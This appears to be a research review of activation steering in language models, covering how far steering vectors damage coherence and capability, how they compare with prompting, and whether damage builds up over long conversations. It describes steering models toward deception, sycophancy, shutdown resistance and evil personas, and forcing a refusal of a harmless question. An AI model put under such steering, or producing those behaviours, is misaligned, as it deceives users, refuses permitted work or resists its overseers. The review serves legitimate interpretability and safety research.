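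This is weaker evidence for a manifold than it looks. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants, and the data it fits form a smooth hump. Nearly any mechanism by which stronger steering does more harm would produce a similar hump. The fit relates utility to steering strength and does not use any measurement of how far activations lie from the manifold. Utility is also a narrow measure, because it falls whenever the model comes to prefer a third answer, even a good one. The measurements do support the more modest claim that performance peaks near zero strength and declines gradually on either side.

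### Steering along the manifold

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) located a manifold directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations over all the questions with the same answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages forms a loop, with the days in calendar order. The output probabilities also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on the right day and much of the rest on neighbouring days.

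The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the loop or in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step. Probability passed from each day to the next along the loop, but on the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call "teleportation". In some of their tasks, unrelated tokens together had more probability near the middle of the line than any single answer of the right type.

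They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the model's natural ones, summed over the whole path. The loop scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93. Straight lines also did worse for months, letters and ages, by an average factor of 2.8 over the four tasks. The researchers then ran the test in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curved path more closely than a straight line did ($R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42).

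Curvature therefore matters more when the move is longer. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday would lie inside it by 10% of the radius, and the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday by 78%. Both ends of each line are on the loop, so a push that stops partway leaves the activation off the loop, while a push that goes all the way produces a normal activation again. This fits poorly with the idea that a stronger push is always worse, although the formula in *Why Steering Works* does allow a steered activation to meet the manifold again.

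Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect with numbers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right average and spread. Steering it in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700 moved the average, but halfway there the predictions had also become much too widely spread. Steering along the curved path largely kept the spread. The straight line had a specific side effect, but the model still produced a list of numbers.

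Neither experiment gave the model much chance to correct the disturbance, because Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32 and Sarfati and colleagues made this comparison on activations from the last layer. Both studies also examined only the next token, for concepts with a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the concepts that still need testing, and it isn't obvious what would lie on a path between refusing and complying.

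### Error-correcting basins

Steered models often still write coherent text, which is puzzling if leaving the manifold is so harmful. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's layers move disturbed activations towards regions that produce coherent output, which they call basins.

To map the basins they used a circular probe. It starts from an activation $x$ and rotates it through a full circle in some direction $u$ without changing its length:

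$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length one and $\theta$ is the angle of rotation. The researchers passed every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector. Speed is how much the output moves for a small change in angle. The layers squeeze nearby activations together where speed is low, so that a small disturbance shrinks relative to its surroundings, and push them apart where speed is high.

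They applied the probe to activations from ordinary text and to three kinds of synthetic activation, in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Norm growth is modest for natural activations and those near them, and much higher farther away. At many layers, it is slightly higher for natural activations than for those immediately around them.

| Activation | What it has in common with natural ones | In the low-growth basin? | On the small peak? |
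|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | – | Yes | At many layers |
| Gaussian | Average and covariance | Yes | No, or barely |
| Shuffled | Average and spread of each coordinate | Yes | No, or barely |
| Norm-matched | Range of lengths | No | No |

At many layers, the norms of synthetic activations shrink while those of natural ones grow. At the layer that best separated the two, a natural activation's norm grew more than a Gaussian one's 96.5% of the time in Qwen and 99.7% in OLMo. The model can therefore process synthetic activations differently even when they have the same mean and covariance as natural ones. A check that compares steered activations with such summary statistics could easily miss the difference.

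The difference fades as synthetic activations pass through further layers. Finlayson and colleagues inserted them at various depths in Llama and found that their norm growth gradually approached the natural rate. A norm-matched activation entered a low-growth basin almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations. The researchers read this as error correction. This finding is the most direct evidence against the view that an activation off the manifold stays off it, but it concerns only norm growth. An activation could regain a normal growth rate and still carry the wrong information.

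On a circle through two natural activations, a high-speed barrier usually separates them into different basins, whereas two synthetic activations generally share a basin. This suggests a different account of steering, in which a successful push moves the activation over a barrier into a neighbouring basin, where later layers settle it.

The researchers illustrate this with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along the refusal direction, many tokens have two basins. The activations lie in the compliance basin when the model answers "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusal basin when it answers "How do I poison someone?" The researchers then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later, unsteered activations tended to fall in the refusal basin too. The text itself presumably helped, since a reply that opens with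 a refusal makes more refusal likely.

In this example, the model's activations return to a normal region after the disturbance, but that region corresponds to a different answer. Error correction can therefore keep a steered model fluent without restoring what it would otherwise have said.

The refusal maps show only a few replies, so Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test with languages. They steered English text towards Chinese and counted how often the most likely next token was Chinese. With one tuned strength for all tokens, the share was 68.1% on held-out Wikipedia text and 74.8% on other web text. Choosing each token's strength to reach the low point of the Chinese basin raised the shares to 69.1% and 77.9%. The basins evidently carry some useful information about how strongly to steer, but a single tuned strength gets most of the benefit.

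### Why a moderate push may be absorbed and a strong one may not

Other measurements show how the correction might work. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked activations after a steering vector was injected and compared them with those from an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the disturbed activations turned back towards the undisturbed ones. Some of this would happen even if the injected component stayed the same size, because activations normally grow as they pass through a model, so a fixed addition becomes a smaller share of the total. But the injected component also shrank, roughly exponentially, which this growth can't explain.

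A possible cause is that layers routinely undo part of what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, adjacent layers tend to add partly opposing vectors on ordinary text, without any intervention. When the researchers increased one layer's contribution, up to double its normal size, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. Beyond double, the next layer's capacity to correct began to diminish.

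The correction also depends on the direction of the disturbance. To a first approximation, a layer that receives a small disturbance $\Delta$ along one of its characteristic directions passes on $(1+\lambda)\Delta$, where $\lambda$ varies by direction. At $\lambda = -1$ the layer cancels the disturbance, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it enlarges it by half. Patrawala and colleagues found that $\lambda$ clustered near both values for the main components of the previous layer's output. A layer could therefore cancel one steering vector and amplify another of equal length. The researchers suggest that developers may need extreme steering strengths to overcome this correction, but they didn't test the idea on steering vectors.

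A steering vector may affect a model's later layers even when random noise of the same size has little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured the resulting change in a late layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern called an activation plateau, but larger ones had a clear effect. In their worked example on Gemma 2 9B, rotations toward directions for wealth and gender produced a larger change than rotations toward random directions at every angle. The wealth and gender directions were built from contrasting prompts, as steering vectors are.

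They also compared pushes along one direction with pushes split between two. The comparison yields an exponent, which is 2 if the model is as sensitive to a mixture of the directions as to each one alone, and higher if it is more sensitive to each one alone. The average was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.03 for random ones. If the model is equally sensitive to the two directions, an exponent of 2.42 means that an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than a push along one direction to break the plateau. The effect is consistent across the models but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a tendency to return activations to a manifold, rather than a mechanism that detects particular concepts.

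This makes it plausible that moderate steering does little damage. The later layers shrink the parts of the push that they normally correct, and the rest may settle in a neighbouring basin that corresponds to ordinary text. A strong push can exceed what the layers can correct, or overshoot the basin it was aimed at. A push that the layers corrected completely would change nothing, so the useful strengths lie between the edge of the plateau and the point where correction fails. That range probably differs between vectors and between prompts.

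Geometric measurements don't yet show where the range ends. The experiments measure strength in multiples of a vector, angles of rotation, or multiples of a layer's own output, and these units are incompatible. Only direct tests of the steered model's text can show how much a given strength reduces coherence and capability. The geometric measurements also mostly follow a disturbance through one pass of the model, and Finlayson and colleagues removed nearly all the preceding text in some of their experiments. In normal use, steering disturbs the model again at each new token, and the layers just above the intervention write to the attention cache before the model has fully corrected the disturbance.

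## How much coherence, capability and control does steering cost?

In tests on single answers, weak steering usually does a model little harm, but strong steering can make it useless. The strength at which serious harm begins depends on the model, the vector and the test. Written answers can become incoherent while multiple-choice scores stay roughly the same. A vector that shifts a behaviour as intended on average may also have no effect on a particular input, or shift the behaviour in the wrong direction.

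### The steering sweet spot

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early quantitative study of these costs in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and politics. Each feature is a direction in activation space that a separately trained network had linked to a recognisable concept. They added each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5, which the researchers called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. A test on medical research questions gave similar results.

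The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. But the value of 5 is in that study's own units and doesn't carry over to other models or other kinds of vector. The researchers also tested only 29 features out of millions and estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed small losses within that range.

Behaviour still changed in unintended ways within this range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

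### Steering compared with prompting

Anthropic made only a preliminary comparison between steering and the obvious alternative, asking for the behaviour in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison central to SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompting and two use fine-tuning.

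The task was to include a given concept in answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers used up to 500 concepts and built each vector from 72 pairs of answers, with the concept in only one answer in each pair. They tested most adjustable methods at 14 strengths, which for a difference-of-means vector ranged from 0.2 to 5 times its basic setting.

One metric scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. To combine the side effects, the researchers averaged the losses:

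$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{M_j(0)-M_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

$M_j(\alpha)$ is the model's score on metric $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, with higher scores being better, and $s_j$ is the width of that metric's scale. A value of 0.10 means that scores fall by an average of 10% of the scale's width.

No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model without causing larger side effects. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The combined scores weight each metric equally, but this choice hardly affects the comparison with the prompt. Yang and colleagues redrew the weights a million times, and in more than 99.8% of draws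 for each model, no method beat the prompt on both concept and side effects. When nearly all the weight was on a few metrics, the figures were still 89% and 92%.

Prompting isn't better for every purpose. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, and a prompt has no setting for strength. The prompt's wording also matters. The second prompting method was a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. On the larger model in English, that sentence and A-PSR raised the concept score by about the same amount (1.45 and 1.41), but the sentence lowered relevance by 0.51 points and A-PSR by only 0.20.

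The researchers then kept each method at its best overall strength and switched the instructions from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Scores are out of 2, and changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance loss, English / other | Fluency loss, English / other |
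|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

The difference-of-means vector, the common form of steering, introduced the concept as well in the other languages as in English but did more than twice as much damage. Among methods that worked well enough in English to compare, relevance losses grew for 11 of 13 on the smaller model and 14 of 15 on the larger, including both prompting methods, though the model-written prompt still reduced relevance only slightly. A developer who tunes a vector on familiar prompts and checks only that the behaviour still appears on new ones would miss the extra damage.

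### Coherence losses that benchmarks miss

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a wider gap between steering and prompting. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including writing in capitals, deception and imitating Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, one of which was the same Llama model.

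The steering averages probably exaggerate the loss at a well-chosen strength, because they cover all trials, apparently including those at the highest strengths, where coherence approached zero. The trends across strengths are more informative. Coherence fell steadily as strength increased, while the target behaviour rose and then declined, so steering past the peak made both worse. For most behaviours, the peak came at low to moderate strengths.

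How well steering worked also depended on the type of behaviour. For personality traits, it did about as well as prompting the same model (steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for how clearly the trait came through, and prompting 87.9). For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. They used one layer throughout, so a better choice of layer might have narrowed the gap.

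*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can make a model's text incoherent while barely lowering its score on MMLU, a standard benchmark. The researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and one that fabricates information. Coherence, as scored by GPT-4.1-mini, fell in both directions, but it fell at lower strengths and more steeply when the models were steered towards a persona. MMLU scores dropped by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the fabricating one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

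Two other common checks did little better. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, fell modestly and only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, which the researchers calculated by feeding the steered text back to the unsteered model, didn't reliably track the collapse. On Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence didn't fall equally. Perplexity can also stay low when a model repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The small rise in perplexity that *VISPA* reported is therefore weak evidence that its steered text was coherent.

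The MMLU scores probably stayed steady because the answer to a multiple-choice question is very short. Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the response, so the vector acted on very few tokens. When Anthropic steered the question too, MMLU accuracy collapsed. The two studies also used different models, vectors and strengths, so this comparison is only suggestive.

All these coherence scores come from language models acting as judges, and their reliability varies. Yang and colleagues used a judge that had earlier been validated against five people. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another, so the judge was about as good as a person at a task on which people don't agree closely. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) checked a judge against three human raters on free-form answers about disputed facts. It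 scored 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80 they had required in advance, and they stopped relying on it for firm conclusions. Noise in the judge's ratings could explain a difference of a few points, but not a drop from 88 to 49.

The definition of incoherence also differs between studies. Izawa and colleagues used a rubric that penalises made-up information, so successfully steering a model towards the fabricating persona lowers its coherence score.

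### How much steering fits within a capability budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest steering effect that kept accuracy loss within a set limit, rather than measuring the loss at a given strength. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to shutdown, in four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The limit was a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). A strength qualified only if, on every test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit.

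Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. To pass, a setting again had to clearly affect the behaviour and stay within budget.

| Budget | Cases where some steering qualified, out of 56 | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the settings that failed did so because they didn't stay within budget. Some of these failures may be false alarms, as Raj points out. For example, if steering fixes 2.5% of 1,500 answers and breaks another 2.5%, there is no true loss, but the confidence interval still includes losses of up to about 1.1 points, so the setting fails.

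The 3-point budget limited losses only on the tests it covered. When Raj tried the settings chosen under it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model solves by writing out its working, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average suggests the same weakness in multiple-choice tests that Izawa and colleagues found. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.6%.

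Raj also offers a remedy for the incompatible units in which different studies report steering strength. Relative strength divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Across all four models, settings with a larger $\eta$ tended to raise perplexity more (rank correlation 0.82) and reduce maths accuracy more (0.57). The second correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained, so a single safe value of $\eta$ is unlikely.

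Apart from Anthropic's, these studies measured almost exclusively models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models might tolerate steering better, or their concepts might overlap less, but neither is established.

### Does a vector work on every input?

A steered model can remain fluent and capable and still not do what the developer wanted. Braun studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour or personality trait. Many steering vectors shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, but the effect often varied from question to question and was sometimes negligible or reversed. Tan and colleagues had reported in 2024 that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all.

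Luo and colleagues built a steering vector to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic and tested it on 128 questions. On average, it moved the gap between the logits of the two answers by 4.2 in the intended direction, which is a large effect. But on at least seven questions it moved the gap by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, and for a safety measure those seven may matter more than the average.

Steering vectors also have weaker effects on material that differs from what they were built from. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions on one topic and tested them on another. The average effect was still in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but vectors that had clearly worked on their own topic typically kept less than half their effect on the new one.

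Moving from multiple choice to free text can change the result. When Raj had a language model score written answers from 0 to 4, sycophancy changed as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. But fabrication rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered up or down. Raj also discarded 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. The scores leave out these failures.

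A vector may even control something other than the trait it is named for. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. A truthfulness vector should help with the first prompt and do no harm with the second. They tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and scored each model automatically in two ways. In three of the four combinations, the vector raised scores when the user was wrong and lowered them when the user was right, as if it made the model contradict the user. The exception was Qwen when it chose between complete answers. But when human raters read free-form answers, the vector barely helped Qwen, while DeepSeek corrected users' mistakes 17 percentage points more often and did no worse when the user was right.

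Braun found two geometric properties that predict which behaviours a vector will steer reliably. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector $v$ and the activation differences $\delta_i$ from the individual training pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i\cdot v}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well. The other property is how cleanly the two kinds of example separate along the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which uses steering geometry to reduce the search for good settings, measures this with the discriminability index that Braun proposed. In its standard form the index is

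$$d' = \frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their spreads. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 1 puts 31% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a $d'$ of 3 puts 7% there. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor description of how the model represents the behaviour.

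Bas and Novak seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.05). But they measured the raw difference between the two groups, whereas $d'$ divides it by the spread, and groups that are far apart on average can still overlap heavily. Bas and Novak also judged success by how strongly the trait appeared in written answers, not by how consistently a vector shifted a choice between two options. Both results could be right, in which case a developer should check the spread and not rely on the length of the vector.

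### Disturbance or unwanted content?

If abnormal activations cause the damage, any vector that pushes a model equally far from its normal range should do similar harm. But a steering vector can also carry concepts that its maker didn't intend, as when the gender-bias feature changed answers about age. The intended behaviour may also lower a score. The remedy depends on the cause, because cleaner training examples might remove an unwanted concept but wouldn't make a large push smaller.

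Prompting leaves the model's computation alone, so it helps to isolate how much the behaviour itself reduces quality. In SteerScope, the fixed prompt lowered relevance by 0.51 points on the larger Gemma, so some of the relevance lost under steering comes from introducing an unrelated concept. But neither prompt lowered English fluency by more than 0.05 points on either model, while difference-of-means steering lowered it by 0.26 and 0.14.

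Reversing the vector gives another clue. For a small push $v$, the change in any smooth score is approximately

$$\Delta(v) \approx g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where $g$ is the slope of the score at the unsteered activation and $H$ its curvature. The first term depends on what the vector points towards, and it changes sign when the vector is reversed. The second stays the same. Doubling the push doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so unwanted content should matter most at low strengths and disturbance at high ones.

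The evidence fits that pattern loosely. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors slightly improved MMLU scores on the smaller Gemma, and that reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the gain came from the vectors' content. In Anthropic's study, accuracy fell at high strengths in both directions for all 29 features, which looks more like disturbance. However, the approximation becomes inaccurate for large pushes, and a reversed vector can carry unwanted content too.

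A random-direction control tests the same idea by replacing the steering vector with random ones. Averaged over many random directions, the first term cancels and only the effect of disturbance remains. It is hard to decide when a random vector is equal in strength to the steering vector. Matching their lengths is simplest, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are somewhat less sensitive to random directions than to meaningful ones, so a random vector of equal length may disturb the model less. The alternative is to adjust each random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, measured as a KL divergence.

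Raj used both kinds of matching, plus a third control that rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the labels within each training pair. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while all three controls had effects near zero. A generic disturbance therefore doesn't explain the intended effect. It could still explain the loss of capability, which Raj didn't measure under the random vectors. Measuring it under the KL-matched vectors wouldn't show the cause either, because they are designed to be about as disruptive as the real ones.

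SteerScope compares a real steering vector with a control vector made by shuffling the labels. In English, the real difference-of-means vector lowered the smaller Gemma's relevance and fluency by about 0.26 points each, while the control lowered them by almost nothing at a similar multiplier. If the two vectors were equally long, this would suggest that nearly all the damage depends on the vector's direction. But shuffling the labels tends to shorten a difference of means, because the differences partly cancel, so unless the lengths were equalised, the control may have done less damage because it changed the activations less.

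Beating random directions is also a weak test, because nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to the real vector. Luo and colleagues compared their sycophancy vector with 960 others, all matched by KL divergence. Purely random vectors had 26.5% of its effect on average. Random pushes should cancel out on average, so this suggests that disturbance alone made the model somewhat less sycophantic. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect, although only 9% of such a vector's squared length lies along the real one. A vector could therefore be made up mostly of other directions and still look effective. The result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, but it agrees with Braun's finding that vectors built from different kinds of prompt point in different directions and work about equally well.

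Shuffled labels have the opposite weakness, because they can leave too much of the original vector in place. If all the training differences lie along one line, flipping some of their signs leaves the average on that line. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Braun found high directional agreement among the training differences for the most reliable vectors. This agreement makes overlap more likely, so the control is least informative for those vectors.

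Izawa and colleagues argue that steering damages coherence because the activation passed between layers mixes together everything the model is tracking, so a vector taken from it picks up unrelated information. To test this, they steered only three attention heads, small parts of one layer's attention mechanism that seemed to govern style. With the humorous persona on Qwen, the highest average persona score they could reach while keeping coherence above 80 rose from 17.8 to 60.7. Much of the usual damage is therefore avoidable for that persona. The improvement may come from removing unrelated information, from disturbing the model less, or from both. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure coherence and accuracy under real vectors, reversed ones and random ones of equal length, across the same range of strengths.

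## Does the damage build up over a long answer or conversation?

The damage can build up. In a 20-turn test with steering active at every token, replies under one standard method went from mostly fluent to mostly broken, while the unsteered model stayed fluent. But a study that steered only at paragraph breaks found a steady effect and no sign of growing incoherence. The outcome seems to depend on how often steering is applied and whether the model can still return to a good answer.

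### Two ways for an effect to persist

Steering can affect later tokens by leaving altered entries in the attention cache or by changing which token the model picks. A changed token stays in the text, so it would keep influencing the answer even if a developer switched steering off and recomputed the whole cache.

Researchers can test these routes separately. They can isolate the cache's effect by running the model twice over the same text, once with steering where it was originally applied and once without. They can isolate the text's effect by pasting text generated with steering into a fresh run that has none. Most studies do neither, so they measure the two effects together.

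An effect can persist without growing indefinitely. Suppose each steered token does damage $c$ at its own step, and a fraction $\varphi$ of any damage carries over to the next step. If every token is steered, the damage at step $t$ is

$$d_t = c\,(1+\varphi+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{t-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\varphi^t}{1-\varphi}$$

With $\varphi = 0$, the damage per token is constant from the start. With $\varphi = 0.9$, it reaches about $6.5c$ after ten tokens and levels off at $10c$, so total damage eventually grows in proportion to length. With $\varphi = 1$, nothing fades, so the damage at step $t$ is $ct$ and the total grows with the square of the length. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this form to model how steering shifts activations towards a target behaviour, and they assume that $\varphi$ is below 1.

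A constant risk can also look like compounding if researchers count failed conversations instead of failed replies. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 18% of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one failure, even though the twentieth reply is no more likely to fail than the first. To test for compounding, researchers therefore have to compare quality at different positions in the answer or conversation.

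### Twenty turns with steering left on

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3 8B towards one of five concepts, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, in 30 conversations per method. Each conversation had an opening request and 19 fixed follow-ups that depended on the earlier replies, and the cache carried over from turn to turn. A second language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a score of at least 1 counted as a pass.

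The table gives the share of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
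| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), the researchers' own method, removes the parts of a steering vector that lie along directions in which other concepts, such as incidental topic or style, vary more than the target does. Linear-AcT applies a fitted map to the activations instead of adding a fixed vector.

Under difference-of-means steering, fluency fell by 52 points over the conversation, while the concept continued to appear in about half of the replies. The unsteered model remained fluent, so the length of the conversation can't explain the drop. This is compounding in the sense used here, because the same steering did more harm later in the conversation.

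Xenos and colleagues attribute the collapse to repetition loops. Loops are hard to leave because repeated text makes further repetition more likely. If no conversation ever recovered, a fall from 65% to 13% over 17 turns would mean that about 9% of the still-fluent conversations failed at each turn. The equivalent figure for CCS is about 1%. A constant risk of entering a permanent loop would produce the same decline, even if the push didn't become more harmful over time.

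The test setup probably made the collapse worse than it would be in careful use. The system always picked the most likely token and had no penalty for repetition, which makes loops more likely. The researchers also tuned each method on the first turn alone, and a developer tuning for 20 turns would presumably have chosen a weaker push. Because the methods used different strengths, we can't tell whether CCS lasted longer because its vector was cleaner or because its push was gentler. CCS also lost 15 points of fluency, which amounts to four or five of its 30 conversations.

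With the system prompt, by contrast, replies stayed fluent but the concept gradually disappeared from them, perhaps because the instruction was further back in the context with each reply. A steering vector acts at every token, which may be why CCS kept the concept and outperformed the prompt by the end.

Braun cites a 2024 study by Brumley and colleagues, which similarly found that another type of steering vector made text less fluent when it acted over multiple steps.

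*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested steering on long stories that a model wrote passage by passage, with its own earlier passages as context. The weather in the stories was supposed to follow a planned arc on the Beaufort wind scale. The narrative drifted under every method, so some of the decline comes from long self-written contexts rather than from steering. But incoherence rose most under constant steering, and passages that read like a chatbot's reply appeared almost only in steered stories.

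The same study tested whether steering could repair the damage. The researchers gave the model ten-passage contexts containing varying amounts of degenerate text, then used a degeneracy vector to steer the next passage away from such text. When the vector was always on, the result was indistinguishable from no intervention, so the effect of bad text in the context can evidently persist despite constant steering against it.

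### Steering a larger share of the tokens

If steered tokens make each other's effects worse, steering twice as many should more than double the damage. Data from Eshraghi and colleagues can test this. They steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered 200 ordinary instructions in at most 256 tokens each. In the simplest condition, they chose at random whether to steer at each token. Two language models then judged whether the steered answer was better than the unsteered one.

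| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition | Diversity of word pairs | Steered answer preferred (GPT-5 mini / Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 | – |
| 20% | 25.6 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 51.0% / 53.2% |
| 50% | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 50.1% / 52.3% |
| 80% | 39.9 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 43.5% / 48.5% |
| 100% | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 43.2% / 44.9% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so its logarithm is the right quantity to compare. On that scale, steering 20% of tokens did 18% as much damage as steering all of them, and steering 50% did 47% as much. These figures fit roughly constant damage per steered token, though the margins of error are wide. If damage grew with the square of the share of tokens steered, the figures would be 4% and 25%. Between 20% and 80%, repetition rose slightly faster than in proportion to the share steered.

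A constant amount of damage per steered token doesn't rule out growth with length. In the equation above with $\varphi = 1$, steering half as many tokens halves the damage at every step, but the total still grows with the square of the length. The result is evidence against steered tokens amplifying one another's damage. The scores cover whole answers, so they can't show whether the end of an answer was worse than its beginning. The system also rescaled each steered activation to its original length, limited its component along the steering vector and penalised repeated tokens. These corrections could have reduced growth that would appear in a simpler system.

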